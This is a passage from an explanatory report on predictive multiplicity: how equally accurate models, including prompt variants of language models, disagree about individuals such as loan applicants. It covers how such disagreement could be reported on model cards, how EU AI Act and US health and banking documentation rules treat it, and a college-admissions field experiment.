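The researchers then asked whether competing versions of the old model could have shown in advance which predictions would change. Those versions had already disagreed on 73% to 85% of the predictions that changed after small updates, and on 47% to 68% of those that changed after large updates. On the credit data, the competing models disagreed about only 5% of people, so a bank could warn those applicants that their result might change, although it would miss roughly half of the people affected by a large update.

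Watson-Daniels and colleagues also tested a network designed to estimate its own uncertainty. Its ambiguity was 10% to 14%, compared with 2% to 5% for the ordinary networks. A model that estimates uncertainty better can be more sensitive to arbitrary training choices.

### When the predictor is a large language model

A bank that uses a large language model to assess applications can't train 500 alternatives, and usually nobody else can either, but the bank can vary the prompt. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) defines "prompt multiplicity" by analogy with competing models. The researchers keep the language model fixed, compare prompts that give similar overall accuracy, and count the questions whose answers change. Their measure works for multiple-choice questions, which would include a choice between "approve" and "refuse". Free-text answers are harder to compare because two differently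 worded answers may mean the same thing.

*Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) uses eight prompt templates to classify medical text. Some tell the model to act as a clinical classifier, and others change the wording of the instruction or the required form of the answer. If a bank used eight such prompts to assess a loan application, and six led to approval and two to refusal, the conflict ratio would be 0.25. The bank should first test the prompts on past cases and drop the inaccurate ones, or it will mistake their errors for real disagreement.

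Randomness in text generation can also change a model's answer to the same prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that it can even change whether a model refuses a request. The clinical study therefore also runs the same prompt repeatedly and records how often each answer appears. This takes little effort and shows whether submitting the same application twice could produce different decisions, which would matter to applicants.

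Every prompt still goes to the same model, so all eight could agree because of an accident of training that another equally good model wouldn't share. If the bank has fine-tuned a language model on its own loans, it can repeat the fine-tuning with new seeds and resampled data. The medical imaging study did something similar, starting all 50 networks in each group from the same pretrained network. Neither approach measures the disagreement that would come from starting with a different pretrained model.

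Churn is easier to measure. When a supplier replaces its language model, the bank can run past applications through both versions and count the decisions that change, provided the old version is still available.

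## What a report of disagreement would add to a model card

A provider that has measured how often competing models disagree still has to decide whom to tell and how. The two main proposals from researchers are to add a few lines to the model's documentation and to provide a tool that checks each new case for disagreement as it arrives.

### Proposals for reporting

Marx and colleagues want developers to report ambiguity and discrepancy the same way they report test error. They argue that if the prediction about a person depends on which model the developer deploys, that person should have a say in the choice and be able to contest the result.

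Using a second criterion, such as fairness, may still leave a developer with many competing models to choose from. Marx and colleagues searched the competing models for compas_arrest, the dataset about rearrest, for those with the smallest gap in accuracy between African-Americans and other groups. They found 102 that came within 1% of the best on this criterion too.

In *Rashomon Capacity*, Hsu and Calmon name the model card as a place to report disagreement between competing models. In fields such as criminal justice and education, they would report a conflict even if it affects only one person. They would also report figures that probably understate the disagreement, because the usual practice is to report nothing. Their charts show how disagreement varies across everyone in the data, with separate averages for the most affected 1% and 5%. This is sensible because an overall average could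 hide a few people whose scores conflict badly.

Frohnapfel and colleagues want providers to go beyond documentation and give deployers a way to measure disagreement for every individual.

### Checking one applicant at a time

A provider writes a model card before new applicants apply for loans, so the card can report ambiguity only for past cases. It can break ambiguity down by group and show how it changes with the error tolerance. If ambiguity is 44%, a loan officer knows that many decisions depend on the choice of model, but can't tell whether the decision on a particular application does.

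The tool that Frohnapfel and colleagues have in mind could work like this:

1. The provider builds a set of competing models by retraining and stores a small number of them alongside the main model.
2. When someone applies for a loan, the bank's software runs the application through all of the stored models.
3. The loan officer sees the main model's result and the conflict ratio, which is the share of models in the minority.

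The software could also show the lowest and highest scores, so that the officer can tell a borderline case from a serious conflict.

How many models the provider should store depends on how small a minority the bank wants to detect. If a share s of all competing models would reverse the decision, and the provider stores m of them at random, the chance that the stored models all agree is

(1 − s)^m + s^m

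If competing models were evenly split on a case, ten stored models would all agree only about 0.2% of the time. But if 5% of competing models dissented, ten stored models would all agree about 60% of the time, and 100 would all agree about 0.6% of the time. Ten may be enough for a loan officer who only needs to know about serious disagreement, but an applicant looking for any acceptable model that would have approved the loan needs a much wider search.

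Hsu and Calmon make a small set of models more informative by starting with one and repeatedly adding whichever most increases the average Rashomon Capacity, their measure of how far apart the scores are. On COMPAS data, ten models chosen this way captured most of the variation in scores among 163. Such a set shows the range of scores well but is unsuitable for calculating a conflict ratio, because the procedure favours models that disagree. If four of the ten give a conflicting prediction, that doesn't mean 40% of competing models would.

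Banerjee and colleagues point out that two small random sets of models from the same training procedure can give different results for the same person, so the choice of which models to store can itself be arbitrary. In their experiments, however, sets of fairly modest size closely matched the results from the full set of competing models.

The bank can also compare the tool's results with the card. Suppose the card reports that 20% of past applicants had a conflict ratio above 0.2, but the bank finds 40% in its first few months of using the tool. Its applicants probably differ from the people in the provider's data, so the bank should ask whether the reported accuracy still applies.

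### A sample entry for compas_arrest

The figures in this entry come from Marx and colleagues, although the layout is only a suggestion.

| Line | Entry | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Model class | Linear classifiers with 18 features | The results don't cover other kinds of model, such as decision trees |
| Data | 5,380 records, 80% for training and 20% for testing | The test set has only about 1,100 records, so small differences in error may be due to chance |
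| Test error | 33.4% | The model is wrong about one person in three |
| Error tolerance | One percentage point of training error | Every competing model is nearly as accurate as the baseline on the training data |
| Search method | Exact search by integer programming | The figures don't depend on which models the developer happened to train |
| Ambiguity | 44% of training records | For nearly half of these people, some competing model gives a different prediction |
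| Discrepancy | 17% of training records | Switching to one competing model could change up to about one prediction in six |
| Type of result | Exact for linear classifiers, and a lower bound if other kinds of model also count | Adding other kinds of model could raise both figures but not reduce them |

The size of the test set helps a reader judge whether the tolerance is reasonable. The competing model that changed the most predictions had a test error of 34.5%, or 1.1 points more than the baseline, and the two models disagreed about 15.1% of test records. The margin of error on the difference is therefore

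1.96 × √((0.151 − 0.011²)/1,076) ≈ 0.023

or 2.3 points. Because the test doesn't show that the baseline is really better, it is fair to count the other model as a competitor. (Marx and colleagues balanced the data by oversampling the rarer outcome, so the true margin is probably somewhat wider.)

The last line of the entry matters most when the search is incomplete. If the developer had used only the quick search, the entry should report ambiguity as "at least 10%" and discrepancy as "at least 7%", and state how many models the developer trained and what varied between them.

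A model card could report the share of people with a conflict ratio above, say, 0.2. This would show how serious the conflicts are, but the developer would need a set of retrained models to calculate the share. Reporting ambiguity separately for each group would also be useful, since it differed widely between groups in the related compas_violent data.

### Whether calibrated scores already flag the same people

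A bank with calibrated scores may see little point in training hundreds more models. A score near 0.5 already means that a person's outcome is hard to predict, and the people with these scores are plausibly the ones models disagree about. If so, training more models would only confirm which outcomes are hard to predict.

Whether competing models lead to different decisions depends on how close a score is to the threshold, which isn't always 0.5. If a bank lends only to applicants who score above 0.7, it is very uncertain whether an applicant with a score of 0.5 would repay, but the bank would refuse the loan under any competing model that scores the same person between 0.45 and 0.55.

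A better version of the objection is that scores near the threshold flag the same people as disagreement between models does. The Catalan prison study offers some evidence for this, since most disagreement there concerned people whose scores were close to the threshold. The two approaches may also agree on noisy data if the class of models is what Frohnapfel and colleagues call "well-specified", meaning that it includes one that describes the data correctly.

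However, a score's distance from the threshold doesn't show how stable the score is. The table applies George and colleagues' approximation for the variance of a score, p(1 − p)/n, to four imaginary applicants at the bank. Here n is the number of similar past borrowers.

| Chance of repaying | Similar past borrowers | Standard deviation of the score | Retrained models that would reverse the decision |
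|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 100 | 4.5 points | About 45% |
| 0.71 | 10,000 | 0.5 points | About 1% |
| 0.80 | 25 | 8 points | About 11% |
| 0.50 | 10,000 | 0.5 points | Almost none |

If the bank sent every score between 0.65 and 0.75 to a loan officer, it would flag both applicants at 0.71, although one of those decisions is very stable. It would miss the applicant at 0.80, whose decision is less stable because the bank has seen few similar borrowers.

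Small groups like this occur in real data. Among more than 41,000 people in a bank's telemarketing campaign, George and colleagues found three groups of 14, 16 and 80 people, each defined by one rare characteristic, whose results differed from the general pattern. A calibration check across the whole dataset could easily miss a problem in a group of 14.

Calibrated models can also contradict each other when each uses only part of the available information. Suppose a bank has 400 past borrowers, with 100 in each of these categories:

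| | Owns a home | Rents |
|---|---|---|
| Steady job | 95 repay | 65 repay |
| Casual job | 65 repay | 35 repay |

One model uses only job status, giving everyone with a steady job a score of 0.80 and everyone else 0.50. Another uses only housing, giving homeowners 0.80 and renters 0.50. The models are equally accurate, and both are perfectly calibrated on these borrowers, since 80% of the people who score 0.80 repay and 50% of those who score 0.50 do. But a renter with a steady job gets 0.80 from the first model and 0.50 from the second, and neither score is close to the threshold of 0.7.

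A model that used both features would give this renter a score of 0.65 and settle the question. But a bank can't be sure it has all the relevant features or the right kind of model. Hsu and Calmon conclude that perfect calibration doesn't necessarily resolve multiplicity, because calibration concerns averages over many people, and equally calibrated models can still give the same person different scores.

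The two signals may also differ for new kinds of applicant. Frohnapfel and colleagues suggest that comparing models may be especially important when the people a model assesses differ from those in its training data. For example, a bank that starts lending to recent immigrants may have scores that were well calibrated for its old customers, but its competing models might score applicants with no credit history quite differently, which would be a useful warning.

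Banerjee and colleagues compared checks based on one model with checks based on several. Each check combined how clearly the models favoured one answer with how much their predictions varied when the input changed slightly, and used the result to decide which cases to send to a human expert. They tested language models, including some they had fine-tuned to classify tables of data. The checks based on several models let substantially fewer wrong predictions through and sent only moderately more cases to the expert. This suggests that other models add information beyond one model's confidence, although a comparison with carefully calibrated scores would be stronger evidence.

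Calibrated scores are still necessary, because agreement between models doesn't show how likely an applicant is to repay. A bank could find out how much a per-person tool would add by training a few hundred models once and listing the past applicants with high conflict ratios. The bank could rely on the scores alone if nearly all of these applicants scored close to the threshold. If many didn't, it would need the tool to identify the others whose decisions were partly arbitrary.

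### Cost and trade secrets

Exact search isn't feasible for most models, but an approximate answer often takes little compute. A supplier can retrain a credit model quickly, and probably trained many alternatives while developing the product.

For neural networks, Hsu and Calmon avoid some of the retraining by adjusting the weights of a finished model. They raise one person's score until the error reaches the tolerance, then do the same to lower it. This method found wider differences in scores than retraining from 100 random starting points, and used less computing power. Two searches per person is still a lot for a dataset with millions of people, but a provider could report results for a random sample.

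A per-person tool that runs ten stored models also takes roughly ten times as much computing as a single model each time the bank uses it. The extra computing is trivial for a credit model, but it could make a large language model service much more expensive, even if the provider could afford to train the alternatives.

Secrecy is a weak reason not to add a few percentages to a model card. It is a more reasonable concern with the tool, because a provider that hands over ten stored models gives customers ten more products to examine or copy. The provider could instead keep the models on its own servers and return only the conflict ratio and the range of scores.

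### Narrow searches and small tolerances

A provider that wants a low ambiguity figure can easily get one by training only a few models, varying only the random seed or choosing a tiny tolerance.

In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) show how much the tolerance matters. They trained thousands of models of six kinds on COMPAS data and judged each by its Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. They set the tolerance as a percentage of the reference model's score, then counted the people in the test set for whom at least one acceptable model reversed the reference model's decision.

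| Tolerance | Acceptable models | People with a conflicting decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30 | 25.4% |
| 1% | 275 | 38.4% |
| 5% | 1,405 | 75.8% |

A provider could truthfully report any of these percentages. When the researchers also required the models to do about as well on other measures, including calibration and equal treatment of groups, the figure at a 1% tolerance fell from 38.4% to 22.9%. The extra requirement is reasonable because a bank wouldn't seriously consider a model that is badly calibrated or unfair to one group. But readers need to know about it, or they may compare percentages that measure different things.

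The simplest remedy is to report ambiguity at several tolerances, which makes it harder for a developer to select only a favorable one. A regulator or standards body could also set the tolerance and a minimum search, such as 500 models trained on resampled data. An auditor with the training data and code could then repeat the search.

Chou and colleagues warn that an interested party can also use multiplicity to choose whichever accurate model suits it best. For one-off analyses, such as expert evidence in court, they recommend committing to a search plan in advance. This is less practical for commercial models that change often, so they suggest that firms keep dated copies and judge a disputed decision by the model used to make it. Dated copies would also help with reports of disagreement, since an ambiguity figure for last year's model may not apply to this year's.

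### Low figures and confused readers

A low ambiguity figure could make a model look more reliable than it is, because competing models often share their errors. The two compas_arrest models compared above disagreed about only 15.1% of the test records, so both were wrong about

(33.4% + 34.5% − 15.1%) / 2 = 26.4%

of the records. They agreed about the remaining 84.9%, and 26.4 is 31% of 84.9. Even when these two models agreed, then, their shared prediction was wrong 31% of the time, which is hardly better than the baseline's overall error. The card should print the error rate next to the ambiguity figure, and the per-person tool should never label unanimous cases "safe" or "confirmed".

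Many readers would also struggle with the terms in a line such as "ambiguity: 44%, ε = 0.01". The entry could begin with a plain sentence such as:

"For 44 of every 100 people in the training data, another model that is at most one percentage point less accurate gives the opposite prediction."

This version is longer than the technical one but contains the same information. The loan officer's screen can show an even simpler message, such as "8 of 10 equally accurate models would approve this application".

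Rewording may not be enough. Dhar and colleagues recommend testing short and detailed versions of evaluation reports to see whether readers can find the test conditions, recognise unsupported claims and work out how to challenge them. They would also measure the effort of writing the reports, and run longer pilots to see whether the reports stay usable as models change. Similar trials would suit the sample entry, since a reader who mistakes "44%" for the model's error rate would be better off without the line.

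### Existing templates and visual tools

Some documentation templates come close to requesting this information. The checklist by Reuel and colleagues includes a question about how uncertainty in the choice of model could affect scores, rankings or conclusions from a comparison. A provider could answer by reporting ambiguity, but could also satisfy the question by stating that the competing models all score within one point of each other, without mentioning anyone whose prediction would change.

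Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards in areas such as credit, hiring and insurance. The rules in every area required some documentation of models, but typically little further disclosure. None required developers to commit to a search plan in advance, although some researchers do so voluntarily.

Tools for comparing many competing models already exist, mostly for developers. *VAR* (Jin, 2025) presents a web application that plots each model as a dot. One example compares 152 decision trees. The developer chooses two features for the axes, and each dot's colour shows a third measure, such as the model's training loss. Another view fills the space between the dots with colour to make broad patterns easier to see. Those colours are estimates, so a promising area of the chart may not contain any real model.

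The developers Jin interviewed were especially interested in missing data. Two lending models may be equally accurate overall, but if one relies on credit history, only the other may work for an applicant who has none. A developer could use the chart to find competing models that suit such cases.

Jin also describes two earlier tools that help users weigh simplicity, fairness and ease of interpretation when choosing a model. TimberTrek displays a set of decision trees as a chart of concentric rings. GamChanger serves a similar purpose for generalized additive models, which add up a separate effect for each feature.

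A loan officer needs a different picture, which shows many models' scores for one applicant. A row of dots would probably be enough, with one dot for each stored model's score and a line at 0.7 to mark the bank's threshold. The officer could then see at a glance how many models would approve the loan and whether the others came close.

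## What the law requires providers to document

A supplier that put an ambiguity figure on a credit model's card today would be doing so voluntarily. The EU's AI Act might make this mandatory. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the Act calls for performance information about individual people, and that the conflict ratio can supply it. But their argument depends heavily on a few words in two provisions, and those provisions won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

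US health regulators introduced documentation that clinicians can read, then proposed to scrap it. In April 2026, US bank regulators withdrew guidance that banks should compare their models with alternatives.

### From the provider's tests to the loan officer

The Act's most detailed documentation rules are for "high-risk" systems. These include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and assessing creditworthiness. The last of these would cover the bank's credit model.

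Four articles govern what people learn about such a model's accuracy. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" but sets no minimum. Frohnapfel and colleagues explain that the right level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art. The European Commission has told the standards bodies to consider how well the system does its job, and not to confuse accuracy with "statistical accuracy", the share of predictions that are correct. For a skin cancer detector, doing the job well might mean missing as few cancers as possible.

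Article 11 requires the provider to write a technical file for national authorities. Annex IV lists the contents, which include the system's overall expected accuracy and its limitations. The provider must also explain its key design choices and any trade-offs it made to meet the Act's requirements (European Union, 2024). These explanations are the closest the Act comes to requiring a provider to mention alternative models. Choosing one of several equally accurate models because it is fairer to older applicants is arguably a key design choice, but a provider that kept whichever model its random seed produced probably wouldn't think it had made a choice.

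Deployers get instructions for use under Article 13, but they don't automatically receive the technical file. The instructions must cover the accuracy the provider measured and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it. A loan officer, for example, should be able to understand the model's limitations, interpret its output, avoid relying on it automatically, and overrule it.

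The loan officer therefore depends on what the supplier decided to measure. If the supplier never compared its model with others, neither the file nor the instructions can show how often the models disagree. Usually nobody outside the company has to check the file before the product goes on sale. Among the systems in Annex III, only biometric ones, such as face recognition, may need an outside assessment. For a credit model, the supplier does its own assessment, and an authority can ask for the file later.

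### New dates and late standards

These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not change the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 15.

If a provider starts selling a credit model before December 2027, the rules will apply to it only after a significant change in its design. The regulation doesn't specify whether retraining on new data counts as such a change. This could matter a great deal to applicants, since even a small update can reverse some decisions. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

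Small and medium-sized companies may fill in a simplified version of the technical file, on a form the Commission has yet to design. The Commission may limit some of the Act's requirements for products where other EU laws protect people at least as well, so the rules for a medical device could differ from those for a credit model.

The rules were delayed mainly because the technical standards weren't ready. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards, which providers need because the Act gives little detail. Frohnapfel and colleagues reported in February 2026 that publication had slipped from 2025 to the second half of 2026. In July, the European Union was still citing the "delayed availability of standards" as a reason to postpone the rules.

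The standards could largely determine what a provider must report. Under the European Commission's request to the standards organisations, a system that follows a published harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. If the accuracy standard required only overall and group results, a provider could report those and nothing about individuals. An authority that wanted more would have to overcome the presumption.

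### The argument for individual accuracy

Frohnapfel and colleagues build their case in steps:

1. A high-risk system must be appropriately accurate, and "accuracy" means how well it serves its purpose.
2. Annex IV calls for the degrees of accuracy for "specific persons", and Article 13 for performance regarding "specific persons". A figure for a whole dataset is therefore not enough.
3. The Act doesn't identify these persons, and a supplier can't know whom its customers will assess. The practical solution is to make it possible to check everyone.
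4. If equally accurate models give conflicting predictions about someone, models of that kind can't make a reliable prediction about that person. Disagreement is therefore a measure of individual performance.
5. Providers should give deployers a tool that calculates the conflict ratio for each person.

They state the conclusion in a weaker form, that information about multiplicity "can serve compliance" with the Act, and in a stronger one, that providers should offer the tool "in order to comply". The weaker claim is much easier to defend, because the Act leaves providers much freedom in how they measure performance. The stronger claim holds only if the Act requires results for individuals.

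### The words "or groups of persons"

Annex IV refers to "degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons", and the European Commission's *Article 13* page also uses the phrase "specific persons or groups of persons". Frohnapfel and colleagues replace "or groups of persons" with an ellipsis when they quote the two provisions.

Those four words matter because, with the word "or", a supplier that reports accuracy for men and women, or for younger and older applicants, seems to meet the requirements. Mitchell and colleagues proposed this kind of disaggregated evaluation for model cards in 2018. Someone who read only the shortened quotations would have no reason to consider it.

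Similar wording elsewhere in the Act supports the group reading. Annex IV requires the provider to explain its design choices with regard to the "persons or groups of persons" on whom it intends the system to be used, and the provider makes those choices before anyone applies. Article 4, as amended in July, requires companies that train their staff about AI to consider the "persons or groups of persons" on whom the systems will be used. This cannot reasonably require a software firm to consider each future loan applicant individually.

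A reasonable reply is that neither of those passages contains the word "specific". Lawyers also generally try to read a statute so that every word has an effect, and "persons" would add nothing if the disputed provisions were only about groups.

But "specific persons" can have a meaning without covering every loan applicant. A supplier might adapt a speech recogniser to one patient with a speech disorder and test it on hundreds of that patient's sentences. This would measure a degree of accuracy for a specific person in the ordinary sense. A credit model, however, makes only one prediction about an applicant, which is too few to work out a percentage.

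The group reading therefore seems better for a credit model. The individual reading isn't absurd, and no court has chosen between them because the provisions don't apply yet. Still, it would be unwise for a provider or an applicant to assume that the provider must supply a conflict ratio.

### "When appropriate"

Article 13 requires providers to give deployers information about specific persons or groups only "when appropriate". Frohnapfel and colleagues quote these words but omit them from their summary, which says that the Act requires providers to report performance for specific individuals.

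The matching line in Annex IV has no such qualifier, though the whole list begins with the words "as applicable to the relevant AI system" (European Commission, *Annex IV*). This wording probably gives the provider less discretion, because accuracy for different groups is clearly applicable to a model that assesses people.

This is a problem for the proposal because the loan officer would use a conflict ratio, but the duty is firmer for the file that goes to the authorities than for the instructions that go to the bank. The supplier also first decides what is appropriate, and has commercial reasons to leave disagreement out.

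### Is disagreement a kind of inaccuracy?

Even if the Act did require results for individuals, a conflict ratio would have to count as one. It does so only in one direction. Take the earlier applicant whom 80 of 100 models would approve, with a conflict ratio of 0.2. If the applicant repays, 20% of the models were wrong. If the applicant defaults, 80% were. For a conflict ratio c, then,

share of competing models that are wrong about the person = c or 1 − c

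Since the conflict ratio c is never more than 0.5, at least a share c of the models must be wrong, whatever happens. At a ratio of 0.5, exactly half are wrong, so picking one at random is no better than tossing a coin. This is good support for the claim that models can't predict reliably for people with high conflict ratios.

When the conflict ratio is 0, however, the models are either all right or all wrong. Agreement can hide shared errors, as happened with the chest X-ray models, so conflict ratios alone could hardly satisfy a rule about accuracy. They make more sense as an addition to group error rates.

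### A simpler route through the Act

One legal argument for disclosure doesn't depend on the phrase "specific persons". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* page, the provider must make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". If a supplier knows that retraining its model would reverse the decision for one in five applicants, a loan officer who doesn't know this will read too much into a score of 0.72. The duty to design for human oversight also supports disclosure, because an officer can't sensibly decide when to overrule the model without knowing which results are fragile.

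Frohnapfel and colleagues make a version of this point when they suggest that their tool would inform deployers about a system's limitations, but they argue mainly from individual accuracy. The transparency argument seems stronger to me. It also supports a modest remedy, such as an ambiguity figure in the instructions, just as well as it supports a tool for each applicant.

It is weaker against providers that have not looked for disagreement between models. A provider that trained only one model could say that it knew of no disagreement. An authority might answer that disagreement was foreseeable, given how common it is in published research, but clear guidance would make that argument easier to win. The Commission has to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which would be an obvious place to settle the matter.

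### General-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have separate duties that began to apply in August 2025. They must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, and for national authorities. They must also give information about the model's capabilities and limitations to companies that build it into their own products. (Most open-source models are exempt from both duties.)

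The required documentation covers the model's design, training process, data, computing resources and energy use, along with the reasons for key design choices. For the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", providers must also describe their evaluations, the results and how they identified the model's limitations. These requirements do not expressly include confidence intervals, repeated training runs or competing models.

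The EU's code of practice for these providers, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Its transparency chapter contains a standard documentation form, which also has no field for disagreement between models. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter agree to run rigorous evaluations of systemic risks and to leave a safety margin for uncertainty in their risk assessments. For example, a test might underestimate a model's abilities because the testers didn't draw them out fully. This kind of uncertainty is about how dangerous one model is, and has little to do with whether another training run would have changed the answer about a loan applicant.

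The code also has limited legal force. According to the European Union, providers can rely on a code that the Commission has judged adequate, but following a code doesn't create a presumption of conformity, unlike following a harmonised standard.

If a software firm builds a credit-scoring product on a language model, the product is still high-risk and the firm has to document the product's accuracy. The July amendments require the firm and the model's supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the firm needs to comply. The firm could use this agreement to keep access to old versions of the model, so that it can count how many decisions change after an update.

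### Predictive tools in American health software

The American rule for health software is much clearer about who the documentation is for. The health IT regulator, ONC, certifies electronic record systems, and its HTI-1 rule required their developers to disclose "source attributes" for the predictive tools they supply, so that users can judge for themselves whether a tool is fair, valid and safe. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that a tool counts as predictive if it derives relationships from training data and uses them to produce an output such as a prediction, classification or recommendation.

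HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of the attributes, including who developed and funded the tool, its intended and out-of-scope uses, descriptions of the training and test data, and whether it uses information such as a patient's demographics. Developers had until 31 December 2024 to provide them in plain language, on the screen or through a link. A doctor looking at a patient's risk score should therefore be able to read about the tool that produced it.

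Certification is voluntary, but the rule applies widely because more than 96% of U.S. hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software, according to the National Law Review.

The full list of attributes also covers how valid and fair the tool's predictions were in testing. A developer can mark some entries as unavailable, including results on data from outside sources. The list has no entry for competing models.

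ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* page describes a proposed rule, HTI-5, that would "fully remove" what it calls the AI model card requirements. According to ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*, the change would take effect on the same date as the final rule. In a February 2026 letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) treated the requirement as still current. Anyone relying on it should check whether the final rule has since taken effect.

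According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, the regulator wants to remove the cards because they have no demonstrated clinical utility and because removing them fits the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The concern about utility is reasonable, since many of the analysts in the study by Crisan and colleagues misunderstood an ordinary model card, and doctors may have even less time to read one. But the proposal came out within 14 months of the deadline for developers to comply. That left little time to find out whether anyone used the information, so the lack of evidence is a better reason to study the cards than to remove them.

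### Bank models and their alternatives

Of all these regimes, the old American guidance for banks came closest to addressing competing models. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) called comparison with alternative theories and approaches "a fundamental component of a sound modeling process". The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the guidance and expected banks to document the evidence behind all their modelling choices.

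The regulators also expected "benchmarking", which means comparing a model's inputs and outputs with estimates from other data or models. If the results differed, the bank should find out why. The regulators understood that a difference didn't prove the model wrong, since the benchmark was only another prediction. They also warned that a close match could give a bank a "false degree of comfort", and the medical image studies support much the same warning. They recommended ranges of outputs over single estimates to show uncertainty and avoid "spurious precision".

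A bank that followed this advice for a credit model might well have discovered predictive multiplicity. Its reasons for looking would have been its own, however. The guidance was about harm to the bank, such as financial loss, poor decisions or a damaged reputation. Models A and B from the earlier example each approve six applicants, five of whom repay. At $300 for each good loan and a loss of $700 on the bad one, both earn

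5 × $300 − $700 = $800

The bank has no financial reason to prefer either model. Applicants 1 and 3 would both repay, but which of them gets a loan depends on the model the bank chooses.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with the other two federal bank regulators on 17 April, replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter and looser text. Testing "may include" comparing alternative assumptions and methods, and benchmarking against other models is one option among several. The new text omits the earlier advice about ranges of outputs. The regulators now define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", which leaves even less room for an applicant's interests.

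The regulators also state that the guidance isn't enforceable and that they won't criticise a bank for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. Laws on lending discrimination may give a bank reasons to look for alternative models, but that is separate from documentation.

The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are changing quickly. If a bank replaced its credit model with a large language model, the guidance would therefore not cover the new model, although the regulators say that the bank's general risk controls should still cover such tools. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) bulletin announced a plan to ask for public comments on how banks use AI, including these newer kinds. It also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance for examiners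 on credit scoring models.

### Readers and penalties

| Rules | Who sees the documentation | What can happen if it is wrong | Must it mention alternative models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Authorities can see the technical file; deployers get the instructions | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, or up to €7.5 million or 1% for misleading an authority | No, but the file must explain key design choices and trade-offs |
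| AI Act, general-purpose models | The AI Office and national authorities on request; companies that build on the model | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | No, but the documentation must explain key design choices |
| US health software (removal proposed) | Doctors and other users of the software | The regulator can demand corrections or withdraw certification | No |
| US bank guidance (2026) | Bank staff and examiners | No criticism for ignoring the guidance alone, but action is possible over unsafe practices or breaches of law | No, comparison is optional |

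The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. In July the European Union extended the lower maximum for high-risk systems to "small mid-cap" companies, the next size up.

None of these documents are written for applicants or patients. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* explains that people affected by an AI system have some separate rights to information in the EU, and that the public has a limited right to learn about certain systems. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as the right to non-discrimination, can also obtain documents from the authorities that supervise the market. An equality body investigating a bank could use this power to get a credit model's technical file, but the file would include an ambiguity figure only if the supplier had chosen to calculate one.

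The penalties also fit the problem poorly, because a supplier that reports correct accuracy figures but leaves out competing models has made no false statement. An authority would have to show that the omission itself broke a rule, and of the arguments here, only the one about transparency would help much. This would be far easier to show if the Commission included a line about competing models in its guidelines or on the simplified form it still has to design.

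## How decision-makers respond to scores from competing models

If an applicant's score depends partly on which model a bank happened to keep, the effect on the applicant depends on how the loan officer uses the score. An officer who gives it little weight may make the same decision whichever model produced it, while one who follows it closely passes the arbitrary difference on to the applicant. A large field experiment has tested this in college admissions. In smaller experiments, people saw several predictions at once, and the results suggest that displaying disagreement is not enough.

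### Two possible scores for each college applicant

For *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), Lee, Alvero and colleagues worked with a highly selective US university during its 2022 admissions cycle. The university had stopped requiring standardised tests, applications had increased, and it wanted a score to help admissions officers divide their attention. A model scored applicants from 1 to 10, with 10 going to the tenth it rated most likely to get in. Officers could use the score to decide which applications to read first, but no score automatically admitted or rejected anyone.

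The researchers trained two models of the same type on the same kinds of information, such as school grades and essays. They used one year of applications for Model 1 and two years for Model 2. On past applications not used to train either model, Model 1 ranked a random admitted applicant above a random rejected one 86.9% of the time, compared with 87.8% for Model 2. The researchers treated the two as equally defensible because the older data might have made Model 2 less suited to the coming year.

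The models nevertheless gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants. For each application, officers saw the score from one randomly chosen model and didn't know which model it came from. This design avoids the ethical problem of giving real applicants falsely low scores, because every score came from a model that the university could reasonably have used anyway.

The test is whether officers admitted more applicants when they saw the higher of the two scores.

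| Applicants with two different scores | Number | Admitted when officers saw the higher score | Admitted when officers saw the lower score | Difference in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 scored them higher | 7,166 | 4.5% | 4.2% | +0.29 (0.48) |
| Model 2 scored them higher | 7,139 | 4.3% | 3.7% | +0.56 (0.46) |
| All | 14,305 | 4.4% | 4.0% | +0.42 (0.33) |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall difference is

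0.42 ± 1.96 × 0.33 ≈ −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points

Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions hardly depended on which score they saw. But only about 4% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score, so the estimated effect of 0.42 percentage points would raise an applicant's chances by about a tenth. The top of the interval, about one point, would raise them by more than a quarter. Across all 14,305 applicants, the difference would be about 60 places at the estimate and about 150 at the top of the interval. The experiment rules out the possibility that the score largely decides who gets in, but the effect could still be large enough for applicants to care about.

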